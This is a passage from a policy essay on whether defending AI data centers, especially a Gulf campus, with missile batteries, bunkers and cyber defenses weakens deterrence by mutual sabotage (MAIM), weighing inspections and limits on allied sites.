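Israel faced a similar choice over Iran's nuclear program. In 2012 its defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" as it moved uranium enrichment into a bunker at Fordow, too deep for Israeli bombs. Israel didn't attack that year, so the prospect of losing the chance to strike doesn't make an early strike inevitable. The bunker didn't give Iran lasting immunity either, since American aircraft hit it in June 2025 with bombs weighing more than 13 metric tons each.

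### Thin and thick defenses

Cold War planners distinguished a thin missile defense, which could stop a small attack, from a thick one meant to stop a superpower. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin system against the few long-range missiles the Johnson administration expected China to build. He said in the same speech that a thick defense against the Soviet Union would only lead Moscow to build more missiles.

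The 1972 treaty barred both countries from giving defenses against long-range missiles to other states or placing them abroad. It didn't cover defenses against shorter-range missiles, so the United States could still send Patriots to its allies. A 1997 agreement to define the boundary between the two kinds of defense never took effect. It would have allowed systems such as THAAD, provided they weren't tested against missiles that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers.

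The batteries that the United States could lend a Gulf host would offer little protection against China or Russia. Abu Dhabi is about 2,600 kilometers from the far west of China, well within the roughly 4,000-kilometer range of China's DF-26 ballistic missile. In 2024 the Pentagon estimated that China had about 500 missiles of that class. A THAAD battery with 48 interceptors can fire two at each of 24 missiles, so if China fired 40, the battery would have no interceptors left for the other 16. Russian missiles would probably get through as well, since Ukraine stopped only 8 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles this autumn. A defense that works against Iranian drones would therefore barely change a great power's chance of success, and would give it little reason to attack early.

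A thin defense can be expanded later. Sentinel's critics warned that its large radars, which took the longest to build, could later guide many more interceptors. A Gulf warning network could also support a larger defense, but the shortage of Patriot and THAAD interceptors is unusually credible assurance that nobody will expand it before about 2030.

Even strong defenses would leave other ways to attack a data center. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that near-perfect missile defense would push nuclear rivals toward smuggled bombs and underwater drones. A data center is an easier target than a city for such attacks. Fearon mentions Ukraine's 2025 raid on Russian airfields, which used drones smuggled deep into Russia. A few such drones could wreck a substation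 supplying a data center.

Burying a data center is harder to reconcile with MAIM than defending it with a missile battery, because a deep enough bunker protects chips from almost any conventional weapon. In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that leading data centers were too large and gave off too much heat to go underground easily. A year later Emirati officials were considering burying theirs. A rival could still shut down a buried site by hitting its outdoor equipment, though the chips would survive. Supporters of MAIM might prefer this to an exposed site, because the attack would still cause a delay and the owner would have less damage to avenge.

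### Cyber defense removes the mildest options

Air defense blocks one step near the top of the escalation ladder, while cyber defense makes the first three harder, which are the least likely to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. A state that wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data center might then fire missiles at it and risk nuclear war.

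MAIM therefore requires a project to keep its models away from terrorists and criminals, yet leave other governments able to watch and sabotage it (Barnett and Scher, 2025, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*). That level of security is roughly SL3 on RAND's five-level scale. Delaney lists staying below SL5 among the policies that would suit someone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence.

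Leaving data centers open to Chinese sabotage conflicts with the usual advice to protect the strongest models from top-priority state operations. It would be particularly unwise at a Gulf campus, because Iran might also exploit a weakness left open for China. China could also use the weakness to steal the model's weights instead of sabotaging them. Some supporters of MAIM might accept theft because it narrows the gap between rivals, but the company and the US government probably would not.

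### Would sabotage deter anyone?

Defending data centers can weaken deterrence based on sabotage only if that deterrence works, and many critics doubt that it does.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identifies three problems with deterrence based on sabotage. First, AI improves in small steps, so it's hard to say which one should trigger an attack, and a foreign government may not see it. Second, a government may lack the will to launch an open attack that could lead to war. Third, sabotage probably only delays a project. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, which he acknowledges are a small sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both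 kept going.

Rivals would also have difficulty telling which projects to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, argues that spies can count chips and buildings but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing than its American competitors. A rival could miss a real superintelligence project or attack a harmless site, especially a large cloud campus that suddenly acquired missile batteries and bunkers.

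Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect sabotage to slow AI for a while rather than halt it, because destroying large sites wouldn't stop researchers from improving algorithms and chips. As distributed training improves, developers may eventually not need large campuses. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt the premise that one state could get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They put the United States and China only months apart.

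Mazarr and two RAND colleagues objected in 2025 that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also feared that the two sides would watch each other so nervously that they would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The first objection applies less to a campus in the Gulf, which is a single target within range of conventional missiles.

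Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from racing toward superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also argue that vague warnings can deter. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem reluctant to test that threshold. According to most forecasts, they say, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that a determined state that presses on anyway has to spend money on hardening, which confirms its "belligerent intentions".

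That last point was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Since March 2026, any owner of a Gulf data center has had an ordinary reason to want concrete and interceptors, so a rival can learn much less from seeing them.

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that deterrence based on sabotage would work, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. These are one person's guesses, but if they are roughly right, protecting a site would put at risk a form of deterrence that probably won't work anyway.

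China may not want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND suggests, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that China might let the United States develop advanced AI first, then steal or copy the results and try to make better use of them.

Work from 2026 goes further and treats protection as the source of stability, in strategies that don't depend on winning the AI race. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects while both disperse, harden and actively defend their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry resilient enough to survive whatever happens on the way to advanced AI.

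Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI will advance. Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress, so no single moment would force a rival to choose between attacking and losing. He concedes that a sudden leap could change this. If AI research becomes fully automated and progress accelerates sharply, the fears behind MAIM and the worry about defended sites will both look more reasonable.

### When the site is in an ally's country

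Most of this debate is about data centers in the United States and China. A campus in a third country such as the UAE is a more tempting target because it isn't on American soil, and the United States has no treaty obligation to fight for the UAE. Suppose this halves the harm the rival would suffer for attacking in the two-year example, from 20 to 10. The rival would then attack early if it thought the chance of a dangerous project was above 14 percent, instead of 25 percent. A crew of American soldiers would raise that harm again, though probably not to the level of an attack on Texas.

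A rival might attack such a site as an intermediate step between a cyberattack and a strike on the American homeland. Washington would get a clear warning, and the host would suffer the damage. The attack would do little to stop an American superintelligence project if most of its chips were in the United States. If a patron defends the overseas site well, the rival loses this option, and the next one, a strike on the American homeland, is more dangerous for everyone.

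Defending the site may also look like shielding the patron's own AI project. American companies, including OpenAI, are due to use much of the Abu Dhabi campus, and satellite images can't show whether its chips are being used to serve customers or to do AI research. Even an undefended campus abroad slightly weakens MAIM, because it gives American companies somewhere else to work if sites at home are sabotaged. Mueller lists this kind of redundancy among allies as one way to make an AI industry harder to attack.

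South Korea's experience shows how a great power may react when a rival defends an ally. When the United States brought THAAD there in 2017, both allies said it was for defense against North Korea. China objected that the radar could see into its territory and help the United States counter Chinese missiles, treating a limited defense against North Korea as part of a larger one against itself. It retaliated against South Korea rather than the United States, restricting group tours to the country and shutting dozens of stores belonging to Lotte, the company that had provided the land. That October, South Korea's foreign minister said the government wasn't considering more THAAD batteries and wouldn't join an American missile defense network.

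An ally can also reassure China. Mueller suggests that an AI partnership that left out China might still calm Beijing if the other members seemed likely to restrain Washington. The UAE, which trades heavily with China, could provide that restraint if it had the right to know what the campus was running and to veto some uses, though American companies would probably resist giving it either right.

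### Protection with conditions

Inspection is the most direct way to combine defense with restraint. In the two-year example, a rival that puts the chance of a dangerous project at 40 percent attacks before the defenses are ready. If inspections lower its estimate to 20 percent, it waits, even though the defenses are still being built. Hendrycks and Khoja propose checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers. In principle, software could examine a site's records and report only whether the operator had broken a rule, which would protect trade secrets.

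*Superintelligence Strategy* expects states to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but MIRI argues that this is circular, because without inspections states can't tell when sabotage is justified. A patron defending an ally's site has an easier way to get inspections, because it can make them a condition of sending an air defense battery. It would still have to choose inspectors whom both China and the companies would accept.

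A patron could also allow a defended site to run finished models for customers but not to train the largest new ones or run large numbers of AI researchers. Inspectors could probably detect a large training run, because its chips constantly exchange large amounts of data. AI researchers would be harder to detect, because thousands of copies of a model working separately look much like thousands of customers. Inspectors would need to know who was using the chips and for what, and a cloud company may not want to tell them.

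MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. For allied sites, that could mean capping the number of chips that any one set of defenses protects. Chips are much easier to count than research projects, but a low cap would rule out the 5-gigawatt campus that made Abu Dhabi worth defending.

Promises could help too. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States might persuade rivals that it wouldn't use an AI advantage to trample them, and suggests that greater confidence on this point might be enough to prevent a war. Delaney doubts that a promise could bind a country once it became dominant, so rivals would probably trust inspections more.

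Mueller warns that a state can't maximize both protection and vulnerability, but he notes that most protective measures give a state little power to attack. A patron can start with the measures a great power has least reason to fear, such as interceptor drones, transformer shelters and a shared warning network. It should secure an inspection agreement before the host starts digging bunkers for its chips, because a suspicious rival has the strongest reason to strike during construction.
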